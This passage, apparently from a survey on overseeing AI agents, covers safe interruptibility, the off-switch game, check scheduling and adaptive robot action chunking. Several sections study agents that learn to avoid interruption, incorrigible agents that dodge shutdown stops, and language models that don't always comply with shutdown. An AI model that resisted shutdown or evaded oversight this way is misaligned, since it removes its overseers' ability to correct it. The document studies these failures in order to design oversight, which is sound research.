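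These interruptions come from outside the agent. In the interruption theorem for options, by contrast, the agent drops its own plan because switching raises its expected reward.

### Interruption schemes

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- a function $I$, which determines from the history so far whether to interrupt, for example because someone has pressed a button
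- a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, which the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still
- a number $\theta_t$, the probability at step $t$ that a requested interruption takes effect.

If $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, its actual behaviour is

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi.$$

The probability $\theta_t$ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. It must then approach 1. The proofs hold, for example, with $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the current state. The agent then ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit to a state and 1% on its ten-thousandth. Few people would accept an emergency stop that failed that often. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

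An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any $I$ and any $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some such schedule lets it learn the original task. More exactly, take the history $h_t$ that the agent has built up with interruptions, and suppose that nobody interrupts it again. Its ordinary policy must then become as good as the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0.$$

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. It also doesn't prepare for them. If someone switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down anything fragile beforehand, but an agent of this kind has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

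### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimates of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

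The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the agent starts in state 1. It can earn 0.9 by staying there or 1 by going to state 2. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, but at least half the time an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing.

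Without interruptions, always choosing the action that earns 1 is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and always staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. With interruptions, going to state 2 is worth at most 1.75, made up of 1 for the first step, up to 0.25 for the second and up to 0.5 for all later steps.

Q-learning's estimate for going to state 2 still approaches 2, because the forced actions don't enter the target. The agent keeps going there, and people can keep interrupting it. Sarsa's estimate includes the forced actions and ends up below 1.8, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

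*Safe Sarsa* makes a small change to fix this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, in the update target. Its estimates then converge to the same values as they would without interruptions.

These proofs require a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that tries every action infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They did not settle whether the approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models with rewards, and the Q-learning result doesn't cover such methods.

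### Several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and sometimes takes over to brake, and Bob rides in the car behind and never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because it loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more by going faster. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

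Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this, because each car also learns from the other's interruptions. So El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents still explore everything, and that the likelihood of interruptions doesn't affect what an agent learns from a given state and set of actions.

Q-learning agents meet this condition if they observe every agent's actions, but not if they see only their own. Suppose two agents earn a reward when they choose the same option, and interruptions push the first agent towards option 0 and the second towards option 1. The first agent finds that option 0 keeps failing but cannot tell that an interruption is the cause.

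The solution is to signal after every step whether anyone interrupted an agent, and to discard the steps where someone did. But discarding data can mislead an agent. If a person interrupts a robot only after it enters a certain room, deleting those steps teaches the robot that it can't get into the room. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because, in their model, the decision to interrupt depends on the state before a step and not on where the step leads.

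*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) showed that when an outside attacker creates dangerous situations, an agent faces a trade-off between escaping them and learning the best long-run policy.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what an agent learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes an agent that treats an interruption as useful information.

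In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait. If it waits, the person lets it act when $U$ is positive and switches it off otherwise.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average. Deferring yields 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot's gain from deferring is

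$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\},$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone.

The robot gains from deferring because its goal is the person's benefit and the person's decision depends on $U$. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. The gain also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing from deferring, and even a tiny chance of a mistake by the person would make it better to act at once.

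### People err, and asking takes time

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise the first objection, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

Suppose the person in the example judges correctly with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields $6q - 4(1-q) = 10q - 4$, which is more than 2 only if $q$ is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, deferring is better only if the person is right more often than the agent's best guess. An agent that is 95% sure its action is good should therefore defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time.

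The type of error matters too. In Anthropic's test of approval fatigue, professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people like them approved every good action and 86.4% of the bad ones, deferring would yield about 2.5. An inattentive person who blocks a few bad actions and no good ones is therefore slightly better than nobody, as long as asking them reduces that yield very little.

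Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case where the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

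Asking also takes time. If waiting reduces the payoff by $c$, deferring yields $6 - c$ and is worthwhile only when $c$ is below 4. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game hold only if feedback carries no such penalty, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) repeats the point. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models both a person of limited reasoning ability and a penalty for sending messages.

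A designer could try to strengthen the incentive by making the agent less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the agent produces, because an agent that is too unsure can't tell which action to propose. The loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

### When the agent is wrong about what it doesn't know

An agent can be uncertain and still consider the wrong range of possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which an action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes it mistake the −50 for +54. Because it believes the action is worth more than 1 in either case, nothing the person says can change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the expected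 value by 2.5, which is more than the other outcomes can make up for.

Carey proposes building in a stop that the agent obeys without deliberating. The person can then ask for the safe alternative and stop any system that does something else, which yields 0.9 on average. This stop resembles the halts described earlier, which an executor carries out without involving the model. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the stop works, the average turns negative again. Compensating the agent for being shut down doesn't reliably help either, because it may still avoid the stop for even a tiny benefit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the usual requirements that such fixes must meet together: the agent must shut down when told to, neither block nor force the shutdown, and otherwise do its job well.

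Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that any agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention has some incentive to make intervention less likely. This includes an agent whose goal is human welfare, since it can reduce the chance of an override without hurting anyone. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to agents that are truly unsure of their goals, and that the number of systems with settled goals is disputed. Tests since 2025 have found that some language models don't always comply with shutdown, but Clark notes that whether these models represent shutdown as undesirable is an open question.

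### An agent that knows more than the person

In the original game, the person has all the relevant knowledge. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of their examples, an assistant has file-deletion code that is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code suits, and only the person knows which system the computer runs. The table shows what running the code is worth.

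| Person's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one. The average over the four cases is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. The best plan therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though it wants the same thing as the person and the person is perfectly rational.

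An obvious remedy is for the assistant to say what it knows. If it can report the code type, the person can choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2, and always asking is again among the best plans. Garber and colleagues proved that this is true whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But partial improvements in what the person knows or what the assistant can communicate can make it ask less often. In a version with three operating systems, the assistant asks less often when the person knows the exact version number. In another construction, the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it can send one extra message.

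In these cases the person is better off when the assistant asks less. But a helpful agent that skips a question looks the same from the outside as Carey's faulty agent. This is a reason to prefer a system that always asks, even if it scores slightly lower.

### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati ruled out overriding an agent that acts without asking, to study what would lead it to ask voluntarily.

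They proved that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent can't gain by acting instead of asking if doing so leaves the person worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then holds almost by definition, since anything that raises one's reward raises the other's. How well it protects the person depends on how well the designer has listed the unsafe actions.

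In a grid world with patches of lava, the penalty was 50 for touching lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, doing both is worthwhile if the risk of lava is above 0.4%. The agent's original route crossed lava three times. After training, the agent reached the goal without touching any, and it and its overseer intervened on 28% of steps.

Overman and Bayati also tested the game on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. However, a second language model played the person, and it oversaw nearly every risky step. The two models can therefore learn to coordinate, but a person tired from answering many requests would probably do worse.

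### Reviewing a batch as a whole

In all these games, the person judges one action at a time. The following extension to batches of actions is a new, unpublished derivation from the rules of the off-switch game.

Suppose an agent submits $n$ actions whose values $U_1, \dots, U_n$ simply add up, and the person knows them all. If the person can judge each action, the batch yields the sum of the positive values. If they can only accept or reject the whole batch, it yields the total, or 0 if the total is negative. For any set of values,

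$$\max\Big(\sum_i U_i,\,0\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i \max(U_i,\,0),$$

because the right side can't be smaller than either the total or 0. The difference between the two sides is the batch's total benefit or its total harm, whichever is smaller.

If one action is worth +5 and another −4, a person who has to review them as a batch accepts both and gets 1, but would get 5 by reviewing them separately and refusing the second.

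The loss grows with the length of the batch. Each action in the table is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Reviewing each action separately yields 6 per action on average at any batch length, and acting without asking yields 2.

| Actions in the batch | Value per action, whole-batch review | Gain over not asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
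| 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

In a long batch, the good actions usually outweigh the bad ones, so the person accepts them all. This also weakens the agent's reason to defer. If review lowers the payoff by 0.5 per action, an agent that submits single actions still gains a lot by asking, but one that submits batches of 20 does better not to ask.

Whole-batch review can be the better choice when the actions depend on each other. If they are all good or all bad together, perhaps because they rest on the same reading of the user's request, one decision does as well as twenty and takes less time. An action may also be worth taking only because it makes another possible. Suppose taking an old database offline is worth −4, and starting its replacement is worth +5 but works only once the old one is off. A reviewer who judges the first step in isolation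 refuses it and gets 0, but one who judges the pair, or reviews each step with the whole plan in view, accepts both and gets 1.

The burden of review can also reverse the result. If each decision lowers the person's payoff by $c$, whether it covers one action or a whole batch, separate review is better only when the expected loss from bundling is more than $(n-1)c$. For the independent actions worth +5 and −4, $c$ must be below 4. But once $c$ is above 2, letting both actions through without review is better still.

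If the application holds each action for approval, as with the invoice script described earlier, the reviewer gets the full value of separate review without shortening the run. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse the whole script gets no more than the batch value, even if they never make a mistake.

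## How often should a person check an agent's work?

A person who can't watch an agent all the time can still inspect its work at set points. Checking after every step may take longer than doing the task themselves, but if they wait until the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this as a scheduling problem, where the best schedule of checks gets the whole task done correctly in the least time. The gap between checks is separate from the agent's commitment horizon.

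### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In one common kind of error, the agent's list of actions said that it had picked 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Most participants dealt with errors in the same four stages:

1. *Confirm:* they compared the latest screen with what they expected.
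2. *Diagnose:* if something was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. *Correct:* they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redo:* they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

The model gives each stage a time. Suppose the person knows that the first $i$ steps are right, and the next check comes after step $j$. If every step takes equally long to inspect and to repeat, the expected time to finish the task is

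$$T(i,j) = c + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{w=i+1}^{j} F_{iw}\,\big[(w-i)\,d + g + (j-w+1)\,r + V(w-1)\big].$$

$c$ is the time for a check, $d$ the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, $g$ the time to explain the correction and $r$ the time to redo one step. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right, and $F_{iw}$ is the probability that step $w$ is the first wrong one. $V(i)$ is the expected time if the person chooses the best next check, so it is the smallest $T(i,j)$ over all possible $j$.

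If the work is right, the person has spent $c$ and continues from step $j$. If step $w$ is wrong, they also inspect the steps up to $w$, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the rest. They then continue from step $w-1$, the last step known to be right.

### A five-step task

In an example by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The correction time $g$ does not affect how checking schedules compare, because every error needs a correction under all of them.

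*Dynamic programming* finds the best schedule by solving the end of the task first and working backwards. If the first four steps are right, only the check after step 5 remains, and it takes 1 unit of time. With probability 0.15, the check reveals an error. Inspecting the error takes 1 unit, redoing the step takes another, and then the person has to check again. The expected time $x$ therefore satisfies $x = 1 + 0.15\,(2 + x)$, which gives about 1.5 units.

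If only the first three steps are right, checking after step 4 takes 3.1 units on average and waiting until step 5 takes 2.4, so waiting is better. Working backwards in the same way gives the whole schedule.

| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| First four | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| First three | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| First two | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| First one | After step 3 | 5.5 |
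| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The person should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5. This takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.7 for a single check at the end and 9.0 for a check after every step. All three figures exclude the agent's first attempt at the five steps. The first check comes sooner because the first two steps fail most often. If it shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the person should check next after step 3.

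### The square-root rule

The full model needs a success probability for every step, which users rarely know. The following approximation, for tasks with similar steps and rare errors, is new and unpublished.

Suppose a person checks every $m$ steps and each step goes wrong with a small probability $e$. The checks take $c/m$ per step. A run of $m$ steps contains an error with probability of about $em$. On average the error is halfway through, so the person inspects about $m/2$ steps and the agent redoes about $m/2$. Dividing by the $m$ steps in the run gives a total time per step of

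$$\frac{c}{m} + \frac{e\,m\,(d+r)}{2}.$$

The first term falls as the gap grows and the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{e\,(d+r)}}.$$

If a check takes 10 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong, and inspecting and redoing a step takes 10 seconds in total, the best gap between checks is 10 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the best gap is 20 steps. Cutting the error rate to a quarter only doubles the gap, because a longer run has more chances for an error and more work to redo when one occurs.

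The estimate of $e$ can be rough, because checks and repairs take 2 seconds per step at the best gap of 10 steps and only 2.5 seconds per step at a gap of 5 or 20.

In the five-step example, where a fifth of steps go wrong on average, the formula gives a gap of 2.2 steps, close to the exact answer of gaps of 2 and 3. The formula also agrees with Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. In the simulation, a single check at the end was best once 99% of steps succeeded. At that success rate, the approximation gives about 27 seconds for one check and its repairs, and 28 for two.

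The model counts the agent's redo time as the user's time, which makes sense if the user waits for the agent but not if they do other work meanwhile. In the image-editing task, where the agent gets 91% of steps right, the best gap between checks is about 4 steps for a user who waits and nearly 9 for one who doesn't.

Computer operators had the same problem decades ago. A long computation may crash, so its operators save its state from time to time, but every save takes time too. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best time between saves is about

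$$\sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f},$$

where $T_s$ is the time a save takes and $T_f$ the average time between failures. On a computer where saving took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, the best interval was 21 minutes. This is the same formula with a save in place of a check and lost computing time in place of diagnosis and redoing.

But Young assumed that operators notice a failure as soon as it happens. This is reasonable for a crash, but an agent that picks the wrong date keeps working and shows no sign of the error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that Young's rule still holds approximately when operators find errors late, if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. By the time an operator finds an error, the latest saved copy may already contain it, so the operator has to keep older copies as well.

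### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The agents filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12, or played a cooking game in 16. Between 87.5 and 93% of steps succeeded. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end.

Average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Almost all of it came from tasks with early errors, where the extra checks saved about 29%. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Mid-task checks were also quicker, and the average time per check fell 38%, because there were fewer new steps to consider.

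Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most said the checks hadn't disrupted their work.

The time saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The paired trials had an error in the same place under both schedules, so the comparison covers only runs with errors. At the accuracy rates in the study, about a third of runs would have had no error, and extra checks can only slow those down.

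The study also compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show whether people would have done as well with a check every four steps. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, varying the average number of checks. The task was slow with very few or very many checks, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. So when the steps are alike, most of the benefit comes from making roughly the right number of checks, not from their exact positions.

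### When later checks take longer

The square-root rule assumes every check takes the same time. It still works if a check takes a fixed time to get back into the task plus some time for each new step. The person reads each step once under any schedule, so $c$ should include only the fixed time.

A reviewer checking a growing document, however, may have to reread all of it each time. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) model this case with a fixed number of checks, each of which removes only part of the error. If reviewing takes negligible effort, the gaps before the checks should be nearly equal. If later reviews take more effort, each gap should be at least as long as the one before.

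They tested this with language models in place of human reviewers. An agent wrote an overview of earlier research for each of 40 papers, in ten stages. The overviews averaged 5.06 out of 10 for quality with reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 gave almost the same average, 5.05, but required 60% more reading. Without any review, the average was 3.93. Human reviewers might behave differently.

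Early checks are also useful if errors tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, the first fault typically came 18% of the way through. A check at the halfway point would usually come well after that fault.

### Do errors persist?

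Zhou and colleagues assume that once a step goes wrong, everything after it stays wrong until a person intervenes. The failed runs support this. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response completely removed the faulty belief or plan. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

But Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their data exclude runs in which an agent repaired its own mistake. If agents correct half of their errors on their own before the next check, the effective error rate halves and the best gap between checks grows by about 40%.

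Going back to an earlier state isn't always enough to repair an error either. According to Wang and colleagues, it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. The person's correction in the third stage therefore matters as much as redoing the work.

### Checks that miss errors

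The model also assumes that a check always finds an existing error. In the study of eight people, participants failed to find the error in 5 of 40 trials. Three of these trials were in the cooking game, where participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal, and the participants knew these tests covered only the basics. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

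A better display of an agent's actions may not help people judge its work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record of an agent's actions to show the agent's assumptions more clearly (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The 12 participants found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test with the original display, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

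Suppose each check finds an existing error with probability $q$, independently of earlier checks, and that inspecting and redoing a step take equally long. An error then lasts through $1/q$ checks on average. The second term of the time per step grows by the same factor, and the best gap becomes

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2\,c\,q}{e\,(d+r)}}.$$

If checks find 40% of errors, the person should check about every 6 steps instead of the earlier example's 10. At the best gap, the total time depends on $c/q$, so a check that takes twice as long is worthwhile only if it finds more than twice as many errors.

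In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has accepted a plausible mistake once will probably accept it again, and more frequent checks may also cause approval fatigue, which makes people less attentive. Fewer but more thorough checks may therefore work better than the formula suggests. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix.

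The timing of a check also matters. When a hidden defect came right after a task with a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a visible failure may be a good time for an extra check, and people may not stay alert for long.

A person can also see an error where there is none. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) shows that agents falsely accused of a mistake often damage correct work. Over-correction fell by about 72% when the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence for them or the user confirmed a second time.

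### Before a step that can't be undone

The remaining assumption, that the agent can redo everything, affects the schedule most. Suppose that correcting step 4 of the five-step task takes 20 units instead of 1. The best schedule then changes from checks after steps 2 and 5 to checks after steps 1, 3 and 5. The check after step 3 prevents earlier errors from reaching step 4. The new schedule takes 11.2 units on average, compared with 12.4 for the old one.

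A check after step 3 that covers only finished work can't catch errors in step 4, which account for much of the remaining time. To catch them, the person also has to review the proposed action and approve it before it runs.

In a longer task, moving one check can prevent a lot of harm while adding little time. Suppose a task has 20 similar steps and, as before, 2% of steps go wrong, a check takes 10 seconds, and inspecting and redoing a step takes 10 seconds in total. Even spacing puts the checks after steps 10 and 20, but step 15 sends a payment that nobody can recall.

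With even spacing and perfect checks, the payment has a 9.6% chance of being wrong, because any of steps 11 to 15 may have failed since the last check. Moving the first check to just before the payment reduces that chance to zero. It also changes the gaps between checks from 10 and 10 steps to 14 and 6, which adds about 3 seconds of expected repair time. The move is worthwhile if a wrong payment is at least as bad as losing about 33 seconds, and most are far worse.

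If the checks find only 40% of errors, moving the check from after step 10 to before the payment lowers the chance of a wrong payment from about 20% to 16%. Keeping the check after step 10 and adding one before the payment would lower it to about 12%. With checks this weak, a delay during which the bank can still cancel the payment would help more than further changes to the schedule.

Zhou and colleagues count only time in their model, and suggest that future versions should require checks before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and on actions that affect people other than the user.

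This advice is easy to follow when such actions are rare. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent that makes 150 calls an hour takes about one irreversible action an hour. Some jobs involve far more. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. Other language models checked every irreversible action before it was taken. Runs averaged 17 checks and had as many as 38. At 10 seconds per check, a person would spend nearly three minutes checking an average run.

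In such a job, the person needs a way to decide which irreversible actions to check. They can consider the size of the possible harm, since a small refund matters less than a cancelled order for a whole warehouse, and whether other actions could reverse the effect. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed action and gives the action a reversibility score from 0 to 1. The software relies on hand-written rules about what each tool does, so people have to write new rules for each new set of tools. A mistake in those rules could let an irreversible action through without a check.

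## Can an agent judge for itself how far to commit?

People can schedule their checks around the steps where errors are likely or hard to undo, and an agent could time its own observations the same way. A robot fetching a cup might cross open space in one long run of movements, then look after every one or two as its fingers close around the handle. Black's students did much the same when they worked with a delayed camera.

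The agent has to choose the length of a run before it starts, as in self-triggered control, so it needs a sign of trouble it can detect then. Researchers have tried several signs, mostly on robots whose policy predicts a chunk of movements and can execute any number of them.

### When candidate plans disagree

Liang, Wang and colleagues measure a robot's uncertainty by having it plan the same movement many times. The method in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works as follows:

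1. The policy generates 20 candidate chunks from one observation.
2. For each future step, the method calculates the *entropy* of the 20 proposed actions, which measures how widely they spread.
3. For every possible run length $h$, it averages the entropy over the first $h$ steps. Call this average $\bar{E}_h$.
4. The robot stops just before the average rises most, which means it executes the number of actions $h$ that makes $\bar{E}_{h+1} - \bar{E}_h$ largest. A minimum length ensures that it moves a noticeable distance.

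If the averages for runs of one to five actions are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.2, the largest rise comes after the third action, so the robot executes three. Adding 5 to every average would not change the number of actions. The rule depends on the rise in uncertainty within a plan, so a robot that is equally uncertain about every step may still execute a long run of actions.

On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the robot succeeded 62.0% of the time with this rule and 61.2% with the best fixed length. On LIBERO, the figures were 95.0% and 94.7%. With 2,400 and 2,000 attempts per method, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On a real arm, success rose from 67% to 82% over 60 attempts, but there Liang and colleagues compared the rule only with the policy's default of 16 movements.

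Other methods use the model's *attention*, the weights that set how much each part of the input or plan contributes to the next calculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the later movements in a chunk rely on the same parts of the image as the early ones, even though the scene will have changed by then. Their method ends a run where attention to the first and last movements of the chunk levels off. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) ends the run once attention has spread almost evenly and stays that way, because prediction errors rise sharply near that point.

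### Slowing down before contact

People slow down before they grasp, release or touch something, and policies that imitate them plan similar slowdowns. *PACE: Phase-Aware Chunk Execution for Robot Policies with Action Chunking* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these slowdowns to choose when the robot looks. This method is unrelated to the PACE of Li, Yang and colleagues described in the first section.

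1. The method calculates the planned speed at each step of the chunk and smooths out small fluctuations.
2. It searches for dips in speed that follow a clearly faster stretch. The training demonstrations determine how deep a dip must be.
3. The robot executes the chunk up to the first such dip in either arm, then looks again. If there is no dip, it continues to the maximum length.

This raised success to 64.2% on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 900 attempts at each task. The best of three fixed lengths reached 57.8%, and the entropy rule and the attention method of Wang and colleagues both reached about 59%. Finding the dips takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and needs only one candidate chunk.

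The three fixed lengths were 5, 25 and 50 movements. A fixed length tuned to each task would be a tougher comparison. On a bell-ringing task, for example, success peaked at runs of about 6 movements, fell by nearly 40 percentage points at around 25 and peaked again near 35.

### Learning from success

*Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses trial and error to find good run lengths. The method leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network that receives the current state and the whole planned chunk, then picks how much of the chunk to execute. At first it picks at random. The robot attempts the task many times in simulation and earns a reward only when it succeeds. Training makes a run length more likely if it led to better results than expected.

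When the robot attached a leg to a table, success rose from 70.3% with the best fixed length to 95.2%. In another task, it had to insert three pegs into tight holes while the researchers added random errors to its movements. Averaged over five error levels, success was 23 percentage points higher than with fixed runs of 6. At the highest error level, fixed runs of 2 did better than runs of 6, so the comparison with runs of 6 overstates the gain there. For the tightest peg, the network often had the robot look again after almost every movement.

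These gains are much larger than those from the entropy rule, but they were measured only in simulation. The policies also received the exact positions of objects, which a robot with only cameras would have to estimate.

### Comparing predicted futures

A robot's candidate plans can differ without any risk, for example if it can reach safely around either side of a bottle. Near a table edge, two almost identical movements can have very different results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, therefore compare the predicted consequences of the plans:

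1. The policy proposes three candidate chunks.
2. A *world model*, a network that predicts how the scene will change after given actions, predicts the result of each. It uses the same random numbers for all three, so the differences come mainly from the actions.
3. For each future step, the method calculates what share of the predicted change depends on the choice of candidate.
4. It checks whether this share starts to rise faster at some point. If so, the run ends there. If not, the robot executes the longest run allowed, which was 10 movements in these tests.
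5. The robot uses the candidate whose predicted future is closest to the average.

On 24 altered LIBERO tasks, success with π0.5 rose from 88.1% to 93.5%. But π0.5 had been using runs of 5, and just lengthening them to 8 or 10 gave 92.9%. The remaining 0.6 percentage points amount to about three attempts in 480. On a real robot with a different policy, success rose from 67% to 72% across 100 attempts.

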